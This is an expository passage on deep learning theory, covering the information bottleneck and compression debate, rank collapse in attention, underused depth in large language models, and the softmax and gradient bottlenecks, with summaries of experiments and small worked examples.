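Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, used a minimal model to show how binning can produce both phases. A single Gaussian input with variance 1 is multiplied by a weight w and passed through tanh. With 30 equal bins, the binned information is:

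| Weight w | Binned information (bits) | True information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0 | Infinite |
| 0.1 | 2.6 | Infinite |
| 1 | 4.9 | Infinite |
| 10 | 2.0 | Infinite |
| 100 | 1.2 | Infinite |

At w = 0.01, all the outputs are close to zero and fall into the two middle bins. As the weight grows, they spread over all 30 bins. At still larger weights, the unit saturates, so most outputs are close to −1 or 1 and fall into the two outermost bins. Networks usually start with small weights that grow during training, so the binned information rises and then falls, even though tanh is one-to-one and the network loses no information.

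The result depends on the choice of bins. When Saxe and colleagues spaced the bin edges to follow the tanh curve, the binned information in the same model kept rising as the weight grew. In a ReLU version, half the inputs give an output of zero and the rest spread over more bins as the weight grows, so the binned information also keeps rising.

Outputs can come to share bins through clustering as well as saturation. If training maps all the inputs of each class close together, the binned information in a two-class problem can fall to about 1 bit. This clustering is a real change in the network and may well be useful, but it is a change in distances, which depend on scale.

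Saxe and colleagues describe linear networks that compute the same function but appear to contain different amounts of information. For example, in a network with one hidden unit, the hidden value wX plus noise with variance 1 contains ½ log₂(1 + w²) bits of information about X, which is 0.5 bits for w = 1 and 3.3 bits for w = 10. Dividing the next layer's weight by 10 cancels the larger w, so without the added noise both networks give the same answers and generalise equally well.

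### Tests of the three claims

Saxe and colleagues then tested all three claims on trained networks. They reproduced the two phases in the original tanh network, using the original code. When they replaced tanh with ReLU in the hidden layers and estimated I(X;T) with 100 bins, the estimate rose throughout training and no compression phase appeared. They found the same difference between tanh and ReLU in larger networks that classified MNIST digits, and with two other estimators. Compression was modest with softsign, which saturates at both ends but more gently than tanh, and absent with softplus, a smooth version of ReLU.

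To separate compression from generalisation, they trained deep linear networks, for which the information can be calculated exactly if one assumes a fixed amount of noise. One network generalised well and another overfitted badly, but neither compressed. A tanh network trained on 30 per cent of the original data compressed substantially but still overfitted modestly. In these cases, compression was neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation.

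They tested the third claim by training on the full data set at every step, which removes the randomness of SGD. The tanh networks compressed about as much as they had with SGD. The shift from steady drift to noisy gradients also occurred in networks that did not compress.

Saxe and colleagues also found a gap in the proposed mechanism. Random wandering may make the weights vary as much as possible across training runs, but that variation is uncertainty about which weights training produces. It does not imply that the weights from any one run leave as much uncertainty as possible about which input the network received.

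Their last experiment addressed the idea that a good network must ignore irrelevant inputs. A linear network received 30 relevant inputs and 70 that contributed only noise. Its estimated information about the irrelevant inputs rose at first and later fell, while the total information showed no compression phase. The fall happened while the network was still fitting the relevant inputs, not in a separate phase afterwards.

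Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby rejected these findings during the paper's public review, arguing that weak estimates of mutual information had hidden the compression. *Visualizing Information Bottleneck through Variational Inference* (2022) mentions this dispute and reports seeing both phases using a different method, which fits an approximate probability distribution to estimate mutual information. Tishby still maintained in the abstract of a March 2018 talk, *The Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Neural Networks*, that the noisy gradients of SGD bring large networks to the bottleneck optimum. He limited this claim to problems that are "successively refineable", meaning roughly that one can extend a coarse description into a finer one without wasting bits.

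The ReLU results show that the compression phase depends on the activation function and the measurement method. They do not prove that ReLU networks keep more information than tanh networks, because neither side's plots show the true I(X;T) of a deterministic network. In the 2019 journal version of their paper, Saxe and colleagues attribute the three claims to the assumptions researchers made to obtain a finite number.

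The claim about SGD is weaker than the others, because full-batch training also produced compression on the original network with the original type of estimate. Better estimates could still reveal a compression phase elsewhere, but they would not show that compression requires SGD's randomness.

### Attempts to make the measurement meaningful

One remedy is to change the network so that the information is finite. Goldfeld and colleagues studied networks that add random noise to each unit's output while they operate. Nearby outputs are then hard to tell apart, and I(X;T) depends on the weights. Goldfeld and colleagues found compression in some of these networks and traced it to the clustering of inputs from the same class. This gives the clusters a proper information-theoretic meaning, but only in networks that contain the noise. The amount of data needed to estimate I(X;T) also grows rapidly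 as layers get wider.

Other researchers kept the networks deterministic and adjusted the bins during training to match the range of each layer's outputs. With these adaptive bins, they sometimes saw compression in ReLU networks too, so saturation is not the only source of the effect. The amount of compression varied widely between random initialisations, and only compression in the last layer was associated with better generalisation. Adaptive bins avoid some problems of a fixed grid, but they are still not part of the network.

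A third approach, quantisation, restricts each unit's output to a small set of values, so a layer has a finite number of possible outputs. When every possible input is available, as in the 12-bit task, researchers can then calculate I(X;T) exactly by counting. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (Nothnagel and Geiger, 2026) reviews experiments from 2021 that used 4, 8 and 32 bits per unit. On the 12-bit task, hidden layers compressed with tanh but not with ReLU. On MNIST, an 8-bit ReLU network compressed slightly. The original tanh result was therefore not purely an artefact of binning, since saturated units can produce identical outputs in finite-precision arithmetic. But Saxe and colleagues were right that some networks do not compress.

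In *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023) proved what they believe is the first rigorous bound linking compression to generalisation for learned representations. The bound depends on the simplicity of both the representation and the function that produces it.

The second condition is essential. A network that has memorised 50,000 random labels could represent each training image by its label alone. With ten classes, that takes at most 3.3 bits per image, so the representation would be highly compressed but useless on new images. The first condition makes the bound uninformative for a deterministic network with continuous inputs, unless rounding or noise makes the information finite.

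Kawaguchi and colleagues say that controlling I(X;T) is one way to control performance, but not a necessary one. Some invertible image classifiers support this. Their input can be reconstructed exactly from their hidden layers, yet they generalise about as well as the best ordinary networks of their time.

### Compression in 375 binary networks

Nothnagel and Geiger avoided infinite information by training binary networks, in which the weights were real numbers but each unit in the fully connected hidden layers output either 0 or 1. A binary unit's slope is zero almost everywhere, which would stop gradient descent, so during training they treated the slope as 1 when the unit's input was between −1 and 1.

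A layer of d binary units has at most 2^d output patterns. To estimate the entropy of the layer's output, Nothnagel and Geiger counted how often each pattern occurred among N test inputs and put these frequencies into the entropy formula. The network is deterministic, so this also estimates I(X;T).

Even finite information can be difficult to estimate. If a layer is so wide that all N inputs give different patterns, each pattern has a frequency of 1/N, and the estimate is

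−N × (1/N) × log₂(1/N) = log₂ N

The result depends only on the number of inputs. Nothnagel and Geiger showed this with 1,000 samples of random bits whose entropy they knew. For 20 independent fair bits the true entropy is 20 bits, but no estimate from 1,000 samples can exceed 10. The estimates were already too low when the true entropy was about seven or eight bits.

The number of samples needed for a reliable estimate grows almost as fast as the square of the number of patterns. By this standard, the roughly 800 test strings in the 12-bit task are enough for a layer of seven binary units, and the 10,000 test images in MNIST are enough for ten. Earlier studies went well beyond these limits, including one that used layers of 20 binary units, which have about a million patterns. For eight units with 8 bits each, a reliable estimate could require around 10³⁵ samples.

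Nothnagel and Geiger therefore concentrated on narrow layers, usually with ten units. They ran 125 experiments three times each, training 375 networks in total. The experiments used the 12-bit task and the image datasets MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10. Each network trained for 3,000 passes through the data, and many experiments used weight decay at one of ten strengths.

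They measured compression as the percentage by which I(X;T) fell from its highest value during training to its average over the last 50 passes. Every group of weight decay experiments showed some compression, and in a large majority the fall was at least 25 per cent. In one MNIST network with 96.8 per cent accuracy, I(X;T) for the last hidden layer ended slightly above log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. This suggests that the layer's outputs had mostly collapsed into ten patterns, one for each digit.

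This compression did not always follow the sequence that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby described. In the three networks whose paths Nothnagel and Geiger show in detail, I(X;T) was highest after the first pass, so there was no initial rise. They suggest that random starting weights give a binary layer varied patterns, whereas small starting weights put a tanh layer's outputs into only a few bins. The rise in I(X;T) during the fitting phase may therefore also result partly from binning. Nothnagel and Geiger's measure counts any fall from the peak as compression, even if the information is rising again at the end of training.

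To test the link with generalisation, they calculated the rank correlation between a layer's final I(X;T) and the network's accuracy on test data. A negative correlation means that networks with more compressed layers were more accurate, as the theory predicts. A positive one means that they were less accurate. These are the results for the last hidden layer in the image tasks:

| Network | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
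|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, widths 1024-20-20-20-10 | −0.76 | −0.36 | |
| LeNet5, a convolutional network | −0.57 | −0.29* | −0.64 |
| LeNet5 with other layer widths | | | 0.49 |
| Smaller LeNet5 | | | −0.26* |
| Fully connected, widths 50-10-10 | 0.38 | 0.77 | |
| Fully connected with one narrow layer | 0.68 | 0.86 | |
| Hourglass, narrow in the middle | 0.78 | 0.60 | |

\* Not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

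Nothnagel and Geiger report 19 correlations, including those for the 12-bit task and some earlier layers. Twelve are significantly positive, four are significantly negative and three are not significant. Two of the positive ones come from layers too wide for reliable estimates. On CIFAR-10, changing the widths of two layers in LeNet5 reversed the sign of the correlation.

Some of the positive correlations arose because some hourglass networks and some networks with one narrow layer had only two binary units in their narrowest layer. Two binary units have only four possible patterns, which cannot distinguish ten classes, so these networks necessarily had both low information and low accuracy. More generally, Nothnagel and Geiger point out that a representation can shrink by losing irrelevant details or by losing information that the task requires.

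The sign of the correlation for a single architecture can also depend on which strengths of weight decay the researcher includes. In the smaller LeNet5, accuracy rose with moderate weight decay and fell when the penalty became too strong. Loss of useful information does not explain every case, however. In the fully connected MNIST network with widths 1024-20-20-20-10, stronger weight decay lowered accuracy but increased I(X;T), which Nothnagel and Geiger found surprising.

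These are small networks with unusual activations, and the reliable measurements cover only their narrowest layers. Within those limits, compression was common but did not reliably predict which networks would generalise.

### Input recoverability in image networks

Reliable estimates of I(X;T) are still out of reach for the wide layers of larger networks. In October 2026, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, published a different measurement for nine convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. A convolutional layer reads its input in small patches. For each layer, they took one patch from each of 40,000 images and fitted a linear decoder, a function that tries to reconstruct the patch from the layer's output. They then tested the decoder on patches from 8,000 other images. Recoverability is the fraction of the patches'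 variance that the decoder reproduces:

R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the patches)

This score does not measure mutual information, because a layer may keep all the information in a form that a linear decoder cannot read. In layers that narrow their input, wider nonlinear decoders did recover more. The score also gives more weight to directions in which the patches vary strongly. It covers a single layer's own input rather than the original image, so it does not measure what the whole network has discarded. Spiridonov and colleagues examined networks after training, so their results cannot confirm or rule out a compression phase.

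Excluding layers that process one position at a time, a linear decoder could reconstruct nearly all of the first layer's input but only 10 to 40 per cent of the last layer's in seven of the nine networks. The most consistent predictor of recoverability was how much each layer had to reduce the dimension of its input. Spiridonov and colleagues measured this by dividing the number of independent directions that account for 98 per cent of the input patches' variance by the number of output channels. Four layers of ResNet50 with identical shapes had ratios of 6.9, 3.5, 6.8 and 7.6, and recoverabilities of 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38, respectively.

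Training had a much smaller effect. Spiridonov and colleagues replaced each layer's weights with random ones and gave the layer the same patches. On average, the trained weights preserved less of the input than the random ones in eight of the nine networks, which is the direction the bottleneck theory would suggest. The largest average difference was 0.10, in AlexNet. In four networks, the average difference was below 0.01, too small to separate from the effect of the choice of decoder.

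## Rank collapse in attention without skip connections

Attention in a transformer replaces the vector at each position with a weighted average of vectors, and repeated averaging makes the vectors more alike. *Attention is not all you need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021) proves that in a network made only of attention layers, the vectors at all positions converge extremely quickly to a single vector, so the information that distinguishes one word of a sentence from another is lost. Real transformers have other components too, and skip connections prevent most of this collapse.

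### What a transformer adds to attention

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector for each. In most current models, a layer updates a token's vector x in two steps:

x′ = x + Attention(LN(x))

y = x′ + FFN(LN(x′))

The "x +" is the skip connection, which adds each step's output to the old vector instead of replacing it. FFN is the feed-forward block, a small network that processes each token separately. LN is layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard size. This arrangement is called Pre-LN because it normalises the input to each step. The original 2017 transformer used Post-LN, which normalises after the addition and so rescales the old vector too.

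### A two-token example

Suppose two tokens have the values 5 and 3, and attention gives each token's own value a weight of 0.75 and the other's a weight of 0.25. The new values are 4.5 and 3.5. The mean is still 4, but the difference has halved. After ten such layers, the difference is about a thousandth of its original size.

With a skip connection, the new values are 5 + 4.5 = 9.5 and 3 + 3.5 = 6.5. The difference has grown from 2 to 3, but the mean has doubled from 4 to 8, so the difference relative to the mean is 0.75 times what it was. After ten layers, this relative difference is still 5.6 per cent of its original size.

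These weights are fixed, whereas real attention computes its weights from the tokens. As the tokens become more alike, so do the weights they produce, which speeds up the collapse. To see this, let the tokens be r and −r, and let the attention score between two positions be the product of their values. Each token's weight on itself then exceeds its weight on the other by tanh(r²), so one layer without a skip connection changes r to

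r tanh(r²) ≈ r³

Starting from r = 0.741, the first layer has the same weights as before, 0.75 and 0.25. The second layer's weights are 0.57 and 0.43, and the third layer's are almost equal. The table gives the remaining difference as a fraction of the original one:

| Layers | Fixed weights | Fixed weights and skip connection (relative to the mean) | Weights computed from the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
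| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.42 | 0.0002 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.32 | 3 × 10⁻¹² |

### The theorem and its proof

Dong and colleagues measure how far the token vectors are from being identical. They subtract from every token the one vector that fits them all best, and take the size r of what remains. For a network with L attention layers, they prove that

r_L ≤ c^((3^L − 1)/2) × r₀^(3^L), where c = 4βH/√d

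Here H is the number of heads per layer, d is the length of the vectors that a head compares to compute its scores, and the constant β limits the size of the weights. The collapse is doubly exponential because the exponent 3^L itself grows exponentially with depth.

The proof splits each token's vector into a part that all tokens share and a difference of size r. The attention score of token i for token j has three parts. The first is the same for every j, so it cancels when attention converts the scores into weights. The second depends only on j, so it contributes to every token's weights in the same way. The third multiplies the two tokens' differences, so it has size r², and it is the only part that can make the weights differ between tokens. Attention applies these weights to differences of size r, so the outputs differ by about r³. Repeating the argument over L layers raises r to the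 power 3^L.

The bound shrinks to zero only if c r₀² is less than 1, so the weights must be small or the tokens fairly similar initially. Dong and colleagues observed collapse well outside this range. But they also trained a single attention layer to move two points around a circle, then applied it repeatedly. The points merged when the layer was 32 units wide, but the convergence was hardly visible at 128 units, where β is larger.

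### What the theorem leaves open about skip connections

With skip connections, the network's output is a sum over many paths, and each path passes through attention in some layers and bypasses it in others. One path bypasses attention in every layer and carries the input through unchanged. Dong and colleagues proved that infinitely many weight settings keep r at least as large as it was at the start, however deep the network is. In their simplest example, the weights make every attention output zero, so the network returns its input.

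This weak result shows only that a network with skip connections can avoid collapse, not that it does so with ordinary weights. It also concerns the absolute size of the differences between tokens. In the two-token example with a skip connection, the difference grows by half at every layer, which satisfies the result, but the tokens still become steadily more alike in relative terms. Dong and colleagues left a stronger guarantee as an open problem.

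In the proven bound for networks with feed-forward blocks, c also includes a factor for how strongly the blocks can magnify differences, so blocks that can magnify them strongly can slow the collapse.

Dong and colleagues then tested three pretrained transformers, BERT, Albert and XLNet, on 32 passages of 128 tokens from Wikipedia biographies. When they removed the skip connections, the token vectors collapsed rapidly in all three. Keeping the feed-forward blocks did not seem to help, but they caution that these blocks had been trained on very different inputs, and expect a retrained network to collapse more slowly. The test therefore shows that these models depend on their skip connections, but not what a network trained without them would do.

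### Signal propagation at the start of training

Collapse also affects learning. Each attention head computes its scores from two weight matrices, the query and key weights. If all the tokens have the same vector, any weighted average of them is that vector, so changing the scores doesn't change the output. Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2022), in *Signal Propagation in Transformers*, proved that the gradients for the query and key weights are then zero, so gradient descent can't train the head to attend to the right tokens.

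Noci and colleagues also studied partial collapse in networks with skip connections. They measured the alignment ρ, the average correlation between pairs of token vectors, which is 1 when all the vectors point the same way. The squared gradient for the query weights is proportional to (1 − ρ)², so at ρ = 0.9 it is a hundredth of its value at ρ = 0.

To calculate ρ at random starting weights, they assumed that attention is uniform and that the feed-forward blocks are linear, and left out layer normalisation. For n unrelated tokens of equal length, their formulas give the following after L layers:

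ρ = (2^L − 1) / (2^L − 1 + n)

With 128 tokens, ρ is 0.33 after 6 layers, 0.97 after 12 and 0.99999 after 24. Skip connections prevent complete collapse at any finite depth, but in this model the network still comes very close to it. ρ stays at about 0.01 at any depth if the output of every attention and feed-forward step is multiplied by 1/√L before it is added.

Other components change the rate of collapse:

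- Dropout, which randomly sets some values to zero during training, prevents collapse at the starting weights, according to *Transformers Get Stable* (2024).
- Longer texts make it worse. *Mind the Gap* (2024) identifies a second kind of collapse, which grows with the number of tokens and accelerates the collapse with depth.
- Masks control which tokens each token can attend to. Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers*, proved that masked attention on its own still collapses exponentially, but that it does so more slowly if each token attends to only a few others or to nearby ones.
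- Layer normalisation can matter too. Dong and colleagues had argued that it plays no role because rescaling cannot increase a matrix's rank, the number of independent directions in it. But collapse is a question of how close the vectors come to a single direction, which rescaling can change. Wu and colleagues refuted the claim, although they also found weights for which attention with normalisation still collapses exponentially.

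In Noci and colleagues' simulations, Pre-LN slowed the rise in alignment when they did not scale the outputs by 1/√L. This is probably because each Pre-LN step adds an update of roughly constant size to a growing vector, so later layers change it proportionally less.

### Collapse in trained transformers

Complete transformers can still collapse during training if they use Post-LN. *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* (2026) describes rank collapse as the main way these models fail. A network that cannot distinguish between its tokens can do no better than predict each token by its overall frequency.

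*The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (Sun, Song et al., 2025) compared Post-LN and Pre-LN using perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. With 130 million weights, both scored about 27. With a billion weights, Pre-LN reached 17.0, while Post-LN failed to train and ended at 1,391.

Hofmann and Mäder (2026), in *Force without transmission*, tested how weak the skip connection must be before a Pre-LN network collapses. They trained language models with 12 or 24 layers and around 10 million weights, multiplying the skip connection by a factor α gradually lowered from 1 to 0.02. The networks collapsed only when α reached 0.02 to 0.03, less than a thirtieth of the strength of an ordinary skip connection. With the skip connection intact, neither larger starting weights nor rising weight decay caused a collapse.

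The collapsed networks behaved as the theory predicts. Their loss was 7.55 to 7.63, close to the 7.64 of a model that uses only token frequencies. In 17 of 18 networks, the gradient for the query and key weights was below 10⁻⁶ in every layer, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 in healthy networks. None recovered in 4,000 further training steps. Adding a penalty for similar token vectors did not help, because its gradient hardly reached the layers that needed to change.

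When Hofmann and Mäder gradually restored the skip connection, the token vectors became distinct again in all 18 networks. This required an α of at least 0.25, about ten times the level at which collapse had begun. The networks' loss remained higher than that of healthy networks for the rest of the experiment, though some of that gap may reflect lost training time.

### How language models use their layers

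Rank collapse makes the vectors of different tokens alike. In large Pre-LN models, the problem is instead that many later layers barely change each token's vector. Depth separation theorems describe what extra layers could compute, but the small changes measured in these later layers suggest that trained models make limited use of the extra depth.

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) studied Llama 3.1 70B, mostly on ten school mathematics problems. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the updates from later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model had a large effect, while skipping one in the second half had little effect on later layers and almost no effect on the processing of later tokens.

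The layers in the second half of the model were still about as important as earlier ones for predicting the current token. Csordás and colleagues concluded that these layers refine this prediction instead of building new intermediate results. They also found no sign that the model used more of its depth for harder mathematics problems or for questions that required more steps.

In another test, they trained linear maps to predict the vectors inside a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from those inside a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model mostly spreads similar computations over more layers.

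Sun and colleagues removed one layer at a time from several models without retraining them. In the Pre-LN models, removing a deeper layer, especially one after the 18th, usually had little effect on accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. In BERT-Large, a Post-LN model, removing late layers hurt performance on SQuAD, a set of questions about given passages, more than removing early ones did. They also measured the angle between the vectors before and after each layer, on a scale from 0 (same direction) to 1 (opposite directions). In Qwen3-8B, this angle was below 0.2 for nearly half the layers.

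*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports underused depth across a range of model sizes, training methods and tasks. How much depth appears underused depends heavily on the measure. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) counts statistically distinguishable states and finds fewer than one per 20 layers in models with at least 7 billion weights. It cautions against concluding that the other layers are wasted.

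### Why later layers do less

Sun and colleagues blame Pre-LN. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) explains the underlying problem with a calculation. If each layer adds an independent vector of length 1, the sum after L layers has a length of about √L. After 64 layers, a new update of length 1 is only an eighth as long as the vector it is added to. Training could compensate by making later updates larger, but weight decay discourages this. Sun and colleagues' abstract describes the growth in variance as exponential, but their proof shows only that it is between linear and exponential.

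Their remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, multiplies the normalised input of layer l by 1/√l. In a model with 7 billion weights, it lowered the loss from 2.69 to 2.50. In later experiments in *LayerRoPE* (2026), however, models with LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, while plain Pre-LN models kept improving up to 256.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DepthBench*, compared ten designs at a fixed size of about 400 million weights, so that deeper models had to be narrower. Two alternatives to the ordinary skip connection benefited from depth. Hyper-connections carry several parallel vectors per token and mix them between layers, while attention residuals let each layer choose a weighted mixture of all earlier outputs. The last column gives the share of pairs of later layers in which skipping the first changed the second's update by more than 45 per cent, in the 32-layer models:

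| Design | Loss with 16 layers | Loss with 32 layers | Strongly dependent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-LN | 2.759 | 2.782 | 1% |
| Hyper-connections | 2.729 | 2.699 | 7% |
| Attention residuals | 2.751 | 2.718 | 16% |

At 1.6 billion weights, attention residuals still benefited from depth, but hyper-connections no longer showed a clear gain.

A more stable version of hyper-connections, called mHC, reintroduced the averaging problem in another form. It mixes the parallel vectors with matrices whose rows and columns each sum to about 1, like the matrix in the two-token example. The product of many such matrices tends towards a plain average. In mHC, the combined mixing had an effective rank of 1.4 to 1.7 out of 4, compared with 2.5 to 2.8 for ordinary hyper-connections. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is why mHC gained nothing from having more than 24 layers.

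These comparisons change the architecture, so they can't separate what a network can represent from what training finds. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (Kapl, Angelis et al., 2025) kept the final architecture fixed. It grew shallow Pre-LN models by repeatedly inserting copies of their middle layers during training, until they were as deep as a conventionally trained model with 1.7 billion weights. On one reasoning task, the conventional model reached its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models kept improving up to the last layer.

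The better of two growing methods raised accuracy from 13.8 to 18.6 per cent on mathematical word problems and from 34.8 to 47.3 per cent on simple reasoning tasks. The loss on ordinary text was the same, at 1.96. After further training on mathematical text, the gap on word problems narrowed, with accuracies of 23.3 and 24.6 per cent. LayerNorm Scaling did not increase the use of later layers in these experiments.

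Both kinds of model can compute the same functions, so a limit on expressivity cannot explain why the conventional one used its later layers less. The training data and objective may also contribute. When Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on mathematics problems, the models did use more layers for later steps of a calculation. They also used more of their depth on the answers when they were not trained to predict the questions.

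## The softmax bottleneck in language models

The final layer of a language model turns a vector of a few hundred to several thousand numbers into a probability for each token in a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000. Because the vector is much shorter than the vocabulary, some collections of predictions are impossible to produce with any setting of the weights. Researchers call this limit the softmax bottleneck. The theorem behind it is correct, but in the most direct test so far, trained models predicted much worse than the limit allows. In 2026 the debate moved to whether the same layer also slows training.

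### The rank limit

Let h be the hidden vector, of length D, that the network produces for a given context (the text so far). Each of the V tokens has an output vector w_v of the same length, and its score is the product z_v = w_v·h. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

p_v = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

We can put the scores for all contexts into one table, with a row for each context and a column for each token. If the rows of H are the hidden vectors and the rows of W are the token vectors, the table is

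L = H Wᵀ

Every row of L is a weighted sum of the same D rows, with the entries of h as the weights, so L has rank at most D, however many contexts there are. The log-probability of token v is z_v − log Σ_u exp(z_u). Converting L to log-probabilities therefore subtracts the same number from every entry in a row, which can raise the rank by at most 1.

*Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2017) proved that if the table of true log-probabilities has a rank above D + 1, every model of this kind gets the distribution wrong in at least one context, even if the network that produces h is arbitrarily powerful. The theorem doesn't give the size of the error.

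Chang, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks*, give the words "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" as an example. If their vectors form a parallelogram, then w_king + w_woman = w_queen + w_man. The scores add up in the same way, so in every context

p_king × p_woman = p_queen × p_man

Suppose only "king" and "woman" are plausible next words, and each should have a probability of 0.49. These probabilities multiply to about 0.24, so the probabilities of "queen" and "man" must also multiply to about 0.24. But those two probabilities can total at most 0.02, so the model cannot produce this distribution.

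### Does the limit matter for real text?

Yang and colleagues suggested that the true table for natural language has a very high rank, because small changes in context can change which words are likely. They could not prove this because the true probabilities are unknown. They proposed a mixture of softmaxes, which computes several softmax distributions from different hidden vectors and averages the probabilities. The logarithm of an average is not a linear function of the scores, so the rank limit no longer applies. Averaging the hidden vectors instead would not remove the limit.

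On Penn Treebank, a small text collection, the mixture lowered perplexity from 57.3 to 54.4 with slightly fewer weights. *Sigsoftmax* (2018) and *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck via Learnable Monotonic Pointwise Non-linearities* (2019) proposed applying a nonlinear function to each score.

The improvement does not prove that rank was the problem. A mixture also lets the model choose something like a topic before it chooses a word, which Yang and colleagues list as a separate advantage. Increasing D beyond several hundred would also have relaxed the limit, but it did not help at the time, which they attributed to overfitting.

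Later evidence suggests that the limit affects small models. *Why do small language models underperform?* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) examines Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes trained on the same text. Models with up to 410 million weights got worse late in training. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, the 160-million-weight model's perplexity rose from 24.6 at its best checkpoint to 32.9 at the end. The models got worse at roughly the same time as one direction suddenly came to dominate the output matrix W.

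Godey and colleagues then froze several larger models and trained new output layers of limited rank on top of them. Predictions became noticeably worse once the rank fell below about 1,000, whatever the size of the model. But the frozen networks had learned to use all their dimensions, so a model trained with a low-rank output layer from the start might perform better at the same rank.

They also built tables of next-token probabilities for four-token contexts. Approximations with 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions could halve the error, but making it negligible took 10,000 to 15,000. However, a low-rank approximation of a high-rank matrix does not necessarily increase the loss much. In the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, the loss began to rise only when the relative error in the output matrix exceeded about 0.6.

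*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) isolated the rank limit from the network's other limitations. Izzo counted which tokens followed each of about 84,000 strings from Pythia's training data, then fit a table of scores with rank 2,560, the width of the Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights. Izzo fit the hidden vectors directly, so no network had to compute them.

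The table matched the observed distributions far better than any of the trained models, including the one with 12 billion weights, so the trained models' errors on this sample must come mostly from something other than rank. This may not hold for the whole training set, which involves about 300 billion predictions and might need a higher rank.

### Two dimensions are enough for the top token

Many uses of a language model depend mainly on the most likely tokens. Godey and Artzi (2026) prove in *Lost in Backpropagation* that a model with only two dimensions can give the most likely token in each context its correct probability to any desired accuracy. They place the V token vectors at different points on a circle of radius 1. To select token k, whose vector is w_k, the network outputs h = αw_k with α > 0. Each token's score is α times the cosine of its angle from w_k, so token k has the highest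 score. As α increases from 0, the probability of token k rises from 1/V towards 1.

This is a possibility result, and exact arithmetic hides its cost. If the tokens are evenly spaced, the gap between the top score and its neighbours' scores is

α(1 − cos(2π/V)) ≈ 2π²α/V²

For V = 49,152, neighbouring scores differ by about 8 parts in a billion. The lengths of h and w_k must multiply to about 100 million to give token k a probability of one half, and to about a billion for 99.9 per cent. Near a billion, 32-bit floating-point numbers are 64 apart, but the scores differ by only about 8, so the computer would round them to the same value. The construction also gives the remaining probability to the tokens nearest k on the circle, even if they make no sense in the context.

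Models of ordinary width don't need such extreme numbers, because random directions in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. With 131,072 random token vectors of length 1 in 576 dimensions, a hidden vector of length 17 pointing along one of them gives that token a probability of about 99 per cent.

In *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, Basri and Jacobs (2026) extend the argument from one token to the m most likely tokens. They prove that even a random output matrix can produce accurate probabilities for fairly large m, and experiments with random and trained matrices support this. They also derive upper limits on how many probabilities a trained matrix can specify. Some limit is unavoidable because h has only D adjustable numbers, so it cannot set more than D probabilities independently.

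Errors on less likely tokens can still matter when a program generates text by sampling tokens. A common safeguard is to discard every token below a probability threshold, but no threshold can remove a bad token and keep a good one that the model rates lower. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Hewitt and colleagues, 2023) uses the output matrix to identify tokens that may have errors caused by the bottleneck. Its method can keep the good token and discard the bad one if the bottleneck caused the wrong ranking.

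### The gradient bottleneck

The output layer also carries the training signal back to the rest of the network. For one prediction, the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores is p − y, where y is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all the others. This gradient has V entries, but the one that reaches the hidden vector has only D:

∂C/∂h = Wᵀ(p − y)

Any part of p − y perpendicular to all D columns of W disappears. Godey and Artzi call this the gradient bottleneck and argue that it makes training less efficient.

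They begin with another rank limit. If a training step changes H by ΔH and W by ΔW, the table of scores changes by

ΔL = ΔH Wᵀ + (H + ΔH) ΔWᵀ

Each term has rank at most D, so the whole change has rank at most 2D. The table of errors p − y over all contexts usually has a much higher rank. If n different tokens each appear as the only observed continuation of some context, as "earth" might after "down-to-", the rank is at least the smaller of n and V − 1. A training step therefore cannot change the scores in exactly the direction that would lower the loss fastest if every score could change independently.

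A high-rank gradient could still lose little signal if a few directions contained most of it and the output matrix preserved them. In the billion-parameter Pythia model, fewer than 1,000 directions captured about 70 per cent of the gradient, but the output matrix is not aligned with those directions. In GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3, the lost part had 95 to 99 per cent of the length (norm) of the full gradient.

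These percentages make the loss sound greater than it is. The lost and surviving parts are perpendicular, so their lengths combine by Pythagoras' theorem. If the lost part is 99 per cent of the full length, the surviving part is √(1 − 0.99²), or about 14 per cent. If the lost part is 95 per cent, the surviving part is about 31 per cent.

To measure the effect on training, Godey and Artzi trained eight models with about 2 billion weights on 11 billion tokens. All eight had the same six transformer layers of width 4,096 and a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. Only the rank D of the output layer differed, from 32 to 4,096. The model with D = 4,096 needed just 700 million tokens to reach the final loss of the model with D = 32, which is about 16 times faster. The final results for six of the models were:

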